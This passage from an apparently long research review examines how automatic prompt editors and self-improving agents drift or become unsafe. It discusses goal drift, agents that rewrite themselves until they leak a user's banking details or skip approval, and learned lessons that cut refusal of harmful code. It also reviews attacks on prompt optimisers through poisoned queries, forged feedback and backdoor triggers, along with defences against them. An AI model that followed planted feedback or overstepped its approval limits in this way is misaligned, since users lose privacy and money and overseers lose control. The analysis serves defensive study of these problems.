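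POaaS makes one pass and compares the result with what the user typed, so changes can't build up. An editor that runs for many rounds has to choose what to compare each version with, and the obvious choice is the previous version. Suppose each version pₜ lies within a distance δ of its predecessor. For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, the most that follows after T rounds is

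distance(p₀, p_T) ≤ T × δ

If each round can change the prompt by a distance of up to δ = 0.08, twelve rounds can change it by up to 0.96, on a scale where 1 means the two prompts have nothing in common. POaaS's own distance measure may not obey the triangle inequality, so the total could exceed 0.96.

The same thing happens with the words of the refund rule. The three edits replace one, two and two of nine words, so each would pass a 25% limit on the share of words replaced since the previous version. The last version has lost four of the original nine words, or 44%, and would fail if the limit were measured against the original. Length builds up faster because the increases multiply. If each version can be 2.4 times as long as the one before, a 300-character prompt can reach almost 24,000 characters after five rounds. The limit would stay at 720 characters if it were measured against the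 original.

Similarly, Wahi notes that even with a limit on the number of edits per round, many small accepted edits can eventually encode a large amount of information. Wahi suggests recording the prompt's total length, the examples added and the cumulative change, and testing behaviour on an independent set of questions where possible. But always comparing with the original prompt will eventually block good edits, so a person could approve a new reference version from time to time, after reading it against the original and not just against a recent version.

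### When a step becomes the goal

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent returns to its main goal after working on a temporary one. The agent managed a simulated investment fund. Its system prompt instructed it to reduce emissions for the first 16 or 32 steps, as a means to a later end, and then to maximise profit. The paper scores drift from 0 to 1. For a fully invested fund, the score is the share of money in the wrong stocks.

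The newer models recognised that the goal had changed, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still drifted noticeably in the final ten steps. In a harder version, the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after it should have switched to profit. After the 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the green ones they already held.

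This is the closest experimental parallel to a subproblem's goal replacing the overall goal, but it involved no prompt editing. The system prompt stated both goals throughout, and only the conversation changed. If models can fail to return to a goal that is still in the prompt, they seem even less likely to return to one that an editor has removed, although Menon and colleagues didn't test that.

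Their other experiments suggest that the conversation can cause drift. Over 30 steps, messages from investors and news reports pressed the agent to abandon profit for the environment. The newer models resisted almost perfectly. When they continued from a history in which GPT-4o-mini had already given in, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal. Because the experiments deliberately pressured the agent, they don't show how much it would drift otherwise.

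One test did change the system prompt. Menon and colleagues had the models maximise profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal to reducing emissions but kept the conversation. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. So an edited prompt may not take effect in a conversation that began under the old one. In the shop, correcting the refund rule might not help a customer already halfway through a chat. A fair test of an edit should include such conversations as well as new ones.

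Wording affected at least GPT-5-mini, which drifted when the prompt didn't explicitly say that the budget included stocks it already held, and stopped drifting when the prompt said so. The setting also mattered. In a simulated emergency department where the agent set the order of a queue of patients, most models recovered fully from GPT-4o-mini's drift. The stock-trading tests used ten random seeds and the hospital tests five. All of the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the differences between model families may no longer hold.

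An editor could make this kind of drift permanent by writing it into the prompt. This may happen if the editor reads transcripts of past work as examples of success and the agent had drifted in those transcripts. That is an inference from these results; the experiments did not measure it.

### Lessons applied too widely

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn from their own experience. One agent, built on the open coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds fixing software problems and summarising the strategies that worked. When the researchers put those strategies in its context and asked it to write harmful code, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

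The strategies came from ordinary programming work. They were added to the agent's stored memory rather than its standing instructions, but the model received both as text before it answered. An editor that wrote the same strategies into a system prompt could plausibly cause similar harm. The experiment compares an agent with memory to one without, so it doesn't show whether these particular strategies caused the harm or whether any long text about solving coding tasks would have done the same.

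In a second experiment, which closely resembles the support agent case, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B. They stored past conversations and their ratings, and gave the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings. With so few test questions, the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs. An average over many rounds could easily hide a change triggered by a single conversation.

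To test more models, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of past experiences themselves, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Without these experiences, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer. With them, top models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good ratings before, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, the agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot. Because the researchers wrote the experiences to suggest a bad lesson, the results show that models will follow such a lesson, but not how often an agent would come up with one.

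Changing the arrangement of model calls, without changing the memory or the model's weights, had a similar effect. An optimiser that arranged calls to improve results on programming tasks produced an arrangement that generated three solutions and chose one. With this arrangement, refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to choose the more detailed solution, which is sensible for ordinary code but makes a harmful program more harmful.

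*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing prompt editing directly. Its personal assistant has access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. As the assistant works through everyday tasks and receives feedback, it can rewrite one part of itself, either its controller files, its memory procedures or its tools. Changing the controller files is prompt editing, because they supply the contents of the system prompt. Das and colleagues then turn the rewriting off and give the same later tasks to the assistant and to a copy that never rewrote itself. These tasks can all be completed without breaking any safety rule.

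The benchmark has 48 sequences of ten tasks. Across three models, the assistants that had rewritten themselves completed 47.2% of 720 later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the copies. The rewritten assistants also broke a safety rule in 316 of the 720 tasks (43.9%), while the copies broke none.

| What the assistant could rewrite | Safety failures out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Controller files (system prompt) | 93 (38.8%) |
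| Memory procedures | 89 (37.1%) |
| Tools and skills | 134 (55.8%) |

The copies had zero failures partly because of how the tests were selected. Das and colleagues kept tests that the unchanged assistant passed and revised them to find ones that only the rewritten assistant failed. Across all the tests they tried, the rewritten assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32.2%) and the copies failed 833 (24.3%). This much smaller difference is a better guide to the effect, but it is still biased because the search favoured tests on which the two would differ. These figures don't show how often either would fail in ordinary use.

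After work on insurance forms, one assistant added a permanent rule to its prompt that the user's full membership numbers should go in every administrative output. Later the user asked it to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner. The request also asked for complete numbers and banking details, and the assistant sent the friend her insurance numbers, bank account number and balance. The unchanged copy handled the same request safely, so the two differed in how readily they complied. Another edited prompt contained the rule "Approval needed → Assume standard delegation thresholds", which told the assistant to continue in cases where it would otherwise have had reason to stop and ask.

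Both rules would have been reasonable with a condition such as "when filling in an insurance form". As with the loose boot soles, the editor kept the action that worked and dropped the circumstances in which it was right. But Das and colleagues attribute failures to the whole series of updates. To show that one sentence was responsible, they would have to test an assistant that differed only in that sentence, which they leave for later work.

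### Would better scores and safety tests be enough?

A designer could reply that these examples mostly show careless evaluation. The shop shouldn't have scored its agent on closed tickets alone, and nobody tested Shao and colleagues' coding agent for refusals while it learned. A better scoring measure, and a safety test on held-out cases before accepting each edit, might remove much of the problem.

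For known harms this is largely right. If the shop subtracts one point for every forbidden refund, the new prompt scores 95 − 15 = 80 against the old prompt's 83, and the acceptance test rejects it. A penalty below 0.8 points per refund would still let the edit through. A test with a few hundred harmful requests would also have detected a fall in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4%, even without identifying which stored strategy was responsible.

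A repaired score can still have a gap of its own. Suppose the shop counts forbidden refunds using the agent's own notes on whether the shoes were worn. An edit that makes the agent more likely to record shoes as unworn would then avoid the penalty. To catch this, the shop would need someone to inspect the returned shoes.

Held-out cases don't solve this either. They protect against overfitting to the validation cases, but if the shop scored new tickets by closure, the bad prompt would score best on those too. Wahi therefore distinguishes new inputs, which can reveal that a prompt overfits the old ones, from a new evaluator, which can reveal that the prompt exploits the first evaluator. A panel of judge models only partly solves the problem, because the judges may share a bias toward long answers or familiar phrases. The safety test, like any acceptance test, should be followed by a final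 test on untouched cases.

Rare failures are another difficulty. A prompt that mishandles 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a single failure:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the safety test allows each version to score one point lower than the previous one, the safety score can fall by 20 points in 20 rounds, just as wording can drift. Each version should be compared with a fixed version that people have approved.

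Lessons applied too widely are the hardest to test for, because the harm appears in situations unlike those that produced the edit. Someone testing a new rule about insurance forms would probably not think to try a message about dinner. Das and colleagues needed a search procedure to find many of their failures. They also trained a monitor that reads a model's reasoning before the model answers. On Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught 90.0% of the harmful outputs with edited controller files, but 54.8% with edited tools. The monitor needs access to the model's reasoning, which many companies hide or reveal only in summary.

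Telling the model to treat past lessons with caution also helps, though not enough. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent that its memories were for reference only, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Neither they nor Das and colleagues measured how much harm remained after adding a safety test to the rule for accepting updates, so the idea that such a test might help is plausible but largely untested.

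Some limits can stay outside the prompt. The shop's payment software could check the delivery date and require staff to confirm the condition of the shoes before it released any money. The agent might still promise refunds that the shop won't pay, which would annoy customers, but no edit to the agent's prompt could make the software pay those refunds.

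## Adversarial inputs to the editing process

Even without an attacker, the shop's editor wrote a rule that gave money away. An attacker can make such a rule more likely by tampering with what the editor reads. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or to the prompt itself, because the editor rewrites the prompt.

### Where outside material reaches the editor

Suppose the shoe shop edits its chatbot's prompt every week, using that week's conversations. An attacker could influence the edits through customers' messages, the chatbot's answers, the ratings from another company's scoring service, a critic model's comments on failures, or the file of lessons from earlier weeks that the editor reads.

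| Input | What the editor has to trust | How long the damage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Task inputs (customers' messages) | The text is a request to answer, not an instruction or a score | One answer, unless an edit builds on it |
| The target model's answers | The answer reflects the prompt, not something planted in the question | One answer, unless an edit builds on it |
| Scores and reference answers | The number measures what its label says, and the "right" answer is right | As long as edits chosen with them stay in the prompt |
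| Written criticism | The criticism describes the real fault | As long as the resulting edit stays in the prompt |
| Stored lessons | The lesson is true and applies to other cases | Every later task or edit that draws on the lesson |

False criticism affects only what the editor writes, so an independent acceptance test can still reject the resulting edit. False scores are more dangerous because they can also affect that test. They determine which answers the editor treats as failures and which of its edits are kept.

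*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that agents with long-term memory can save selected content without inspecting it. If that content becomes a reusable skill, the agent's self-improvement loop then reinforces it.

Repetition also helps the attacker. Suppose the chance that a bad edit is written and accepted in any one round is only 5%. If the rounds are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in 40 rounds is

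1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

A later edit might remove the bad rule, but if the rule doesn't lower the score, nothing prompts the editor to look for it.

*TextReg* (2026), a method for keeping optimised prompts short and general, shows how such systems can keep the editor's inputs apart. Its instructions to the editor label the system prompt, the target model's input, its output and the feedback. They also warn that the feedback may be noisy and ask the editor to identify what is correct. This warning may help with honest mistakes, but it does less against forgery. Labels are only text, so a passage under one label can contain text that appears to belong under another.

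### Poisoning a prompt optimiser

*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared tampering with queries and tampering with feedback. The April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 was both the editor and the target model. TextGrad rewrote the system prompt over 50 steps, each using ten queries with their answers and scores. The starting prompt only told the model to be a helpful assistant.

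The queries came from HarmBench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. Zhao and colleagues split it at random into 100 requests for training and 300 for testing. A reward model scored the training answers, usually for helpfulness, and the editor's instructions were to raise that score. A separate classifier, combined with some fixed rules, decided whether each test answer was harmful. The share of test requests that received a harmful answer is the attack success rate (ASR), and the study's main measure is

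ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR₅₀) − ASR₀

where ASR₀ belongs to the starting prompt and the others to the prompts after each step. Zhao and colleagues chose the maximum because there is no standard number of steps, so an operator might happen to stop at the worst one.

| What the attacker controlled | Score used for editing | ASR at start | Highest ASR | ΔASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
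| Queries | Helpfulness, from another reward model | 0.08 | 0.24 | +0.16 |
| Queries | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.27 | +0.18 |
| Queries and scores | Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.54 | +0.48 |
| Queries with forged feedback inside | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.30 | +0.23 |
| Queries with forged feedback inside | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.56 | +0.48 |
| A tenth of the queries, with forged feedback inside | Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.18 | +0.10 |
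| Queries with forged feedback inside, boundaries marked | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.15 | +0.07 |

Some changes differ by 0.01 from the columns beside them, presumably because of rounding.

Harmful queries alone made the model slightly safer. Even the highest ASR was below the starting value, so all 50 edited prompts must have been safer than the original. After the first batch of harmful requests, the editor added instructions to put safety first, although its only stated aim was helpfulness. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the helpfulness score also rewarded harmlessness, so they tried two scores that separate the two more strictly, one from a different reward model and the other the original reward model's score for correctness. With these scores, the same kind of queries raised the ASR by 16 and 18 points. The damage occurred because the scores did not measure something the operator cared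 about, and nobody had tampered with them. This can also happen without an adversary, but the attacker's queries gave the omission more chances to cause harm.

Controlling the scores produced the largest increase under the helpfulness instruction. The editor was still instructed to maximise helpfulness, but the scores it received measured harm. It could not check the label from a number alone, so it relied on the label and learned to write prompts that disregarded safety. Replacing TextGrad with Trace, an optimiser that works quite differently, gave nearly the same result, +0.45.

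An attacker can forge feedback inside the queries without access to the scoring service. The editor still received the genuine scores, but the queries also contained text that resembled scores and favoured harmful answers. The editor apparently treated this text as coming from the evaluator, which turned a change of −0.02 into one of +0.23. The average genuine score was 0.57, compared with 0.61 in the run without forgery, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a dip could warn an operator. An operator could easily miss it, because the score still rose from its starting value of 0.55.

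Forgery combined with the correctness score did as much damage as full control of the scores. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a strong compounding effect, but it is mostly additive. Changing the score alone raised ΔASR by 0.20, forgery alone raised it by 0.25, and the two together raised it by 0.48. The result still qualifies the paper's main conclusion that feedback is a more dangerous channel than queries, because an attacker can deliver false feedback through the queries. An operator who protects only the scoring service leaves that route open.

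### Marking where each query ends

As a defence, the system marks the start and end of each query, which identifies any score inside the markers as part of the customer's text. This cut ΔASR from +0.23 to +0.07 and returned the average genuine score to 0.61, while adding a few extra tokens. ΔASR was −0.02 without forgery, so the markers removed about two-thirds of the attack's effect.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the defence reduces the attack but doesn't fully prevent it. They tested it against forgeries designed for a system without markers. An attacker who knew about the markers might imitate them. Ordinary software could remove the imitations from incoming messages, but the attacker might also find wording that misleads the editor despite the markers. The +0.07 therefore applies to one fixed attack and could greatly underestimate the effect of an attacker who adapts. Zhao and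 colleagues also suggest, for later work, comparing several independent scores and flagging large disagreements. This would help against a hijacked scoring service but probably do little about forged text in the queries, because that text leaves the genuine scores intact.

Taking the maximum of 50 measurements biases the result upward. If the true ASR stayed at 0.07 throughout and each measurement used 300 independent requests, the standard error would be about 0.015, and the highest of the 50 would be about 0.03 above the true rate. This bias is too small to explain an increase of 0.48 or 0.23, but it matters more for small increases, such as the 0.07 with the defence. The results table also gives only one value per condition, so it does not show how much repeated runs would differ. The maximum is also a worst case. An operator who kept the prompt with the best genuine score might never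 deploy the prompt with the highest ASR, unless the attacker also controlled the score used to choose it.

Most conditions also trained the editor only on harmful requests, whereas an ordinary service would receive harmless ones too. The exception drew 90% of its queries from a mostly harmless collection and still produced +0.10. Zhao and colleagues compare this with the −0.02 from the run on harmful queries alone, but the two runs differ in their queries as well as in the forged feedback. The harmful requests had led the editor to write safety instructions, and an editor that sees mainly harmless requests has less reason to write them. A run with the same mixture and no forged feedback would show how much of the +0.10 the forgery caused.

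### False reference answers

In November 2026, Koh, Lee and colleagues studied a related attack in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, using GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model than GPT-4.1, as both editor and target. Their optimiser, SkillOpt, edits a document called a Skill, which goes before the target model's instructions and so works as a prompt. The attacker could add questions and reference answers to the data but could not directly change the model, the scoring software or the Skill.

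The attack aimed to plant a backdoor, a rule that stays inactive until a particular phrase appears in the input. In one set of experiments, the model answered trivia questions using search results. It learned from 400 questions, 30% of which contained the phrase and had a false reference answer. The questions used to select prompts were all genuine. The final Skill contained the backdoor in all three runs. The model then gave the false answer to all 200 test questions that contained the phrase and to none of the 200 that did not.

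An ordinary held-out test of any size would not reveal this, because its questions don't contain the phrase. In the one run with a matched comparison, the poisoned Skill answered 169 of 200 normal questions correctly and a cleanly optimised one answered 171. In a separate evaluation, the poisoned Skill got 174 right and the starting Skill got 156, so an operator watching accuracy would have seen a successful optimisation. Deleting the rule from that run's Skill stopped the false answers, so an operator who read the Skill and recognised the rule could have repaired it.

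Koh and colleagues show that false reference answers in the training data make correct answers look like failures, which leads the editor to write the rule, while those in the validation data affect which version wins. With ten of the 100 training questions poisoned, the editor wrote the rule in all four runs. The rule stayed out of the accepted Skill when all 100 validation answers were clean, but got in when 5, 10 or 20 of them were false. In the run with ten false validation answers, the winning version scored 77 against the current version's 70, with credit for all ten poisoned questions and 67 of the 90 clean ones. If the current version matched none of the ten false answers, it must have answered 70 clean questions correctly, so the acceptance test would have replaced a better Skill with a worse one. One run at each level is too few to estimate how much poison an attacker needs.

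Clean validation data didn't stop the attack in the larger experiment, though. A backdoor that has no effect on normal questions doesn't change the validation score, so it can enter the prompt as part of an edit that also contains a real improvement. Koh and colleagues call this a carrier effect. Useless sentences accumulate in prompts the same way.

The same attack failed on spreadsheets. The poisoned examples required an extra change to the workbook, but none of the three runs kept an exact rule, and the model didn't make the change in any of 120 triggered tests. The editor's input contained all the necessary details, but the editor generalised from the examples and dropped the specific wording that the backdoor needed. When Koh and colleagues changed the editor's instructions so that it kept such wording, the exact rule appeared in all three runs. SkillOpt's limit on the number of edits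 then removed the rule in two of them. In the third, the rule survived because the proposed edits fitted within the limit, and the model made the extra change in 32 of 40 tests.

A cap on edits can therefore block an attack by accident, but it applies whether or not a rule is malicious and might equally discard a useful edit. The perfect record on trivia questions also calls for some caution, because Koh and colleagues tried four pairings of phrase and false answer in one run, and only the pairing behind the main result kept its exact answer in the final Skill. They also didn't measure whether the model became more willing to fulfil harmful requests. Their results show that a newer model can write a corrupted rule into its own prompt, but not whether it would weaken its safety instructions as GPT-4.1 did.

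### Prompts with several contributors

Sometimes an attacker can submit part of the prompt directly. In collaborative prompt optimisation, several organisations edit a prompt using their own private data, and a server merges their versions and sends the result back for another round. This process assumes that each version is an honest attempt to improve performance on the task. *CPInj* (Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one of three participants submits a prompt designed to cause subtle mistakes. The test used three rounds of merging, with four local edits between rounds.

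The damage varied widely by model and task. On one set of competition maths problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 67% to 64%. The table shows accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. "Detectors" gives the range for four existing methods that look for suspicious contributions before merging, and "anchored merging" is a defence from the same paper.

| Model | No attack | Attack | Attack with detectors | Attack with anchored merging |
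|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 51 | 51–64 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 17 | 28–43 | 47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81 | 18 | 57–74 | 76 |

Two older attacks, which add a fixed piece of text to the prompt, mostly did much less damage. Merging and honest editing tended to dilute or repair them. The new attack survived both and still lowered accuracy when only one participant in 15 was malicious. A corrupted prompt may therefore not correct itself over time. Honest participants edit to fix the failures they see, but they may not trace occasional, plausible mistakes to the instruction that causes them.

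Detectors examine each contribution separately, so a contribution that closely resembles an honest one can pass. On some tasks, accuracy was lower with a detector than without one. Anchored merging compares the merged prompt with the original task description and removes whatever doesn't serve the task. This worked well in most cases, but Gemini's accuracy on PubMedQA was still 25 points below normal. On a logic benchmark, Qwen3-32B scored 57% with anchored merging and 65% with no defence.

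These results can't be compared with those of Zhao and colleagues, although both papers report an "attack success rate". Liao and colleagues use the term for the share of questions whose answers change from right to wrong. Accuracy is the safer measure here, because almost any change to a prompt turns some right answers wrong. For example, one of the older attacks had a success rate of about 7% with Gemini on PubMedQA, even though accuracy rose from 72% to 81%.

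### Lessons that outlast the attack

A corrupted edit stays in effect after the message or score that caused it is gone, and the editing procedure can protect it from removal. In two of the three trivia runs, the backdoor ended up in a section of the Skill that the editor may change only in an occasional larger update, so routine edits couldn't remove it. Koh and colleagues also cite SkillJack, a study in which poisoned experiences became reusable Skills that kept working after the original records were deleted. In such cases, the operator has to inspect or restore the prompt as well as clean up the data.

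Tests of agents with long-term memory give similar results. *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that cutting old material, summarising it and retrieving only the most relevant parts do not reliably remove malicious instructions once they are in memory. It recommends recording each entry's source, keeping untrusted data separate from instructions, and testing these defences against attackers who adapt. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) tracked poisoned information through 155 multi-session tasks. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, but the effect on later behaviour varied substantially between them.

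A stored lesson can do harm even when it is accurate. *OEP* (2026) concerns experiences that were correct where they occurred but don't apply to other cases. Checking them for accuracy would not reveal this problem.

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) studied a defence called SED, which reviews what an agent has done, writes security rules after harmful episodes and gives the agent relevant rules in later tasks. In a simulated workplace chat, planted text led the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly judged this harmful, but often wrote a rule that treated adding people in general as dangerous. The agent then completed 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite someone (36%), compared with all 50 without the poisoned episode. Unrelated tasks were unaffected, and SED still blocked the original attack every time. In a second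 batch of runs, the completion rate fell less, to 52%.

The attack needed only one episode, and adding more made no difference. During later harmless use, the success rate recovered to around 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory. The attack resembles the insurance-form example, where the editor kept an action and lost the circumstances that justified it, except that here someone arranged the episode. Even without an attacker, SED's judge sometimes mistook legitimate actions for harmful ones, although Noor and Jiang did not measure how often.

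Some of their evidence is more reassuring. The attack works only if the agent follows the planted text. Nvidia's Nemotron and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b usually did, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 refused in all 16 trials each, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash refused in all 16 of a separate set. When an agent refused, SED had no harmful episode to learn from. Noor and Jiang also planted false reports of harmful actions in ten cases, and the judge believed none of them, whereas the editor in the GPT-4.1 study accepted forged scores. This is probably because SED's judge could compare a report with a record of the agent's actions, while the editor had no such record for a score. With only ten cases, though, the true rate at which the judge believes false reports could be as high as about 26%.

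Noor and Jiang also tested a check that runs before SED saves a rule. It looks for a condition about who made the request, tries the rule on eight invented legitimate requests, and sends an overly broad rule back for narrowing. The narrowed rule must still detect the original attack. With Nemotron, the check raised success on legitimate requests from 52% to 88%. Showing the rule-writing model a similar harmless episode instead raised it to 82%, which is not clearly different from the check's result. With gpt-oss-120b, the harmless episode did better, raising success from 44% to 72%, compared with 60% for the check. Neither method restored full performance, partly because the agent sometimes refused a legitimate request even when the rule explicitly allowed it.

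## Whether decomposition helps or harms robustness

A corrupted document, score or lesson often enters a system that divides its work among several model calls. Dividing the work could spread the corruption or contain it.

Decomposition could harm robustness because each step that reads outside text gives an attacker another chance. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that plants instructions in the files and tool outputs that agents read, classified 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised. If a corrupted document misleads a single step at a similar rate, say 20%, and three steps read it independently, the chance that it misleads at least one is about 49%.

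The argument also assumes that later steps use the output of earlier ones without checking it. A step that receives a summary has no way to check whether a claim came from the shop's records or from a stranger's document. The argument's last premise is that checking each part separately can miss what the parts do together. In the discount code example, every answer was correct but the refund was too high. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that a harmful request divided into innocuous parts can pass a check of each part. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) lists validating combined behaviour among the field's open problems.

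The opposing argument is that decomposition can improve robustness by giving each step only the text it needs. A step that looks up a delivery date doesn't need the customer's message, and it can't be misled by text it never receives. Narrow steps may also be more reliable without adversarial input. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026), models that had solved tasks one at a time, even Claude Opus 5, failed more of them when several shared a prompt. The models spent less reasoning on each task as the number of tasks grew.

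There are two more arguments for decomposition. If the system records each step's output, someone can look for the first wrong one. A designer can also block edits to some sections of the prompt, so that corrupted feedback might change the tone of a reply but not the refund policy.

### A corrupted document in three steps

Suppose the shoe shop's assistant answers questions about guarantees using the manufacturers' leaflets. One call reads the leaflet, a second applies the shop's policy, and a third writes to the customer. A customer asks about boots with a loose sole. Somebody has tampered with the leaflet, adding an instruction to approve refunds without inspecting the boots.

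| Step | What it sees if everything is passed on | What it sees if only necessary items are passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Read the leaflet | Customer's message, leaflet | Leaflet |
| Apply the policy | Customer's message, leaflet, summary, policy | Faults covered, months covered, fault reported, purchase date, policy |
| Write the reply | All of the above and the decision | Customer's message, decision |

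When each step passes everything on, the planted instruction has three chances to work. If the reading step copies it into the summary, the policy step receives it as a finding about the guarantee. A check that compares each output with its input would pass all three steps, because the summary matches the leaflet, the decision follows from the summary and the letter matches the decision.

When the reading step passes on only the necessary items, no later step receives the instruction. Here, the reading step has to report which faults the guarantee covers and for how many months. Ordinary software can reject anything except faults from a fixed list and a plausible number, so it can block an instruction. This protection disappears if one of the fields accepts free text.

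A false fact gets through more easily. If someone changed the guarantee from 12 months to 36, the number would fit the field and the policy step would accept it. The shop would need an independent record, such as the manufacturer's database, to catch the change.

The steps make the fault easier to find if the shop keeps each step's output. Staff can work back from the letter to the decision, then to the figure of 36 and the leaflet. An automatic editor might wrongly trace the fault to the policy step and rewrite the policy. Locking the policy section would prevent that, but the editor could still write a bad rule into the reading step's prompt.

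Withholding text also loses useful information. The leaflet might say that the guarantee ends if a cobbler has repaired the boots, and the assistant has no field for that. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much such losses reduce accuracy on maths problems, without an attacker. Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, solved 15.0% of 200 competition problems when each of four steps received only the previous step's output, and 55.5% when every step also received the original problem. A single call solved 79.5%. In their main tests, accuracy fell by an average of 15 points when a step condensed the problem into quantities and a question, and by 4 points when it restated the problem more fully.

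One way to restore accuracy is to show the original problem to the step after the loss. On all seven models tested this way, that worked better than showing it to the step before the loss. In the shop, however, this repair would give the leaflet to the policy step, which decides whether to pay, and so let the planted instruction back in.

Another of their repairs is more compatible with security. The researchers told the condensing step in a three-step version to keep every stated relationship between the quantities. Gemma-3-12B's loss fell from 36.5 points to 7.0, even though the later steps still didn't see the original problem. The shop could similarly add a field for conditions, but an instruction might fit in that field too. Bu and colleagues didn't measure this trade-off, and they warn that their figures may not carry over to tasks other than maths.

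The example suggests that robustness depends less on the number of steps than on how many of them read outside text and what those steps can pass on. None of these studies tests this directly, which would require attacking the same task both whole and in parts.

### Which parts of a prompt break most easily

Altering some sections of a prompt also does more harm than altering others. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, EACL 2026) divides prompts into five components: the role, the directive (which states the task), additional information, the output format and examples. The researchers altered one component at a time by inserting special characters, substituting synonyms, deleting words, rewriting sentences or deleting the whole component.

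The tests covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Qwen2.5-14B, LLaMA3.3-70B and Gemma3-12B on biomedical questions, translation, password strength and code writing. The reported attack success rate counts wrong or poor answers, not harmful ones. It includes answers the model would also have got wrong with the original prompt.

The table averages their results over the five models and four datasets, in percent. In the control group, they altered no meaningful component.

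| Component | Special characters | Synonyms | Words deleted | Sentences rewritten | Component deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 53.4 |
| Directive | 60.4 | 59.7 | 61.3 | 59.9 | 84.7 |
| Additional information | 54.8 | 55.2 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 61.8 |
| Output format | 52.8 | 53.6 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Examples | 52.7 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| Control | 54.2 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 61.4 |

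The directive is the most fragile component. Small changes to it raised the failure rate 5 to 7 points above the control's, and deleting it raised the rate 23 points above. Additional information was the next most fragile, but its failure rate was never much more than a point above the control's. The other three components had lower failure rates than the control throughout, so these averages contradict the paper's statement that the control had the lowest rates.

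Zheng and colleagues also conclude that changes to meaning do more damage than changes to characters. The averages don't support this for the directive, where special characters did slightly more damage than synonyms or rewritten sentences. The paper also reports higher rates, omitted from the table, for the fifth of altered prompts whose text became most improbable to a language model.

A model predictably fails without a directive telling it the task, and an editor that rewrites a whole prompt can lose the directive by accident. Locking that section therefore makes sense if accuracy is the concern. The study didn't measure harmful answers, so it doesn't show whether losing safety rules would do as much damage.

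### Typing errors, paraphrases and attacks

Splitting a task into stages can help a model handle damaged input. In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) propose RoP, a method that repairs a question in one stage and guides the answer in another. For the first stage, GPT-4o damages some sample questions, and the APE method searches for an instruction that restores the originals. A model then uses that instruction to correct new questions. For the second stage, APE writes guidance for answering the corrected questions.

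The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems. Without damage or any special prompting, it was 84.3%.

| Change to the question | No repair | Step-by-step reasoning | RoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters shuffled or changed | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 78.4 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| Words that sound alike | 72.2 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
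| Irrelevant information added | 58.9 | 58.4 | 74.0 |

RoP helped most when the question contained irrelevant information. For the other changes, it was at most 2.7 points better than step-by-step reasoning, which needs no repair stage.

The repair stage can also lower accuracy. On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems with swapped words, using only the correction stage lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 60.3%. Adding the guidance raised it to 84.6%, still below the result without repair.

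RoP had small effects on the newer models that Mu and colleagues tested, though all of these models are now old. On algebra problems from the AQUA dataset with altered letters, RoP raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.1% to 81.5% and lowered o3-mini's from 84.7% to 84.3%. With look-alike characters, it lowered o1-mini's from 87.8% to 85.4%. The test set has about 250 questions, so each difference is six questions or fewer.

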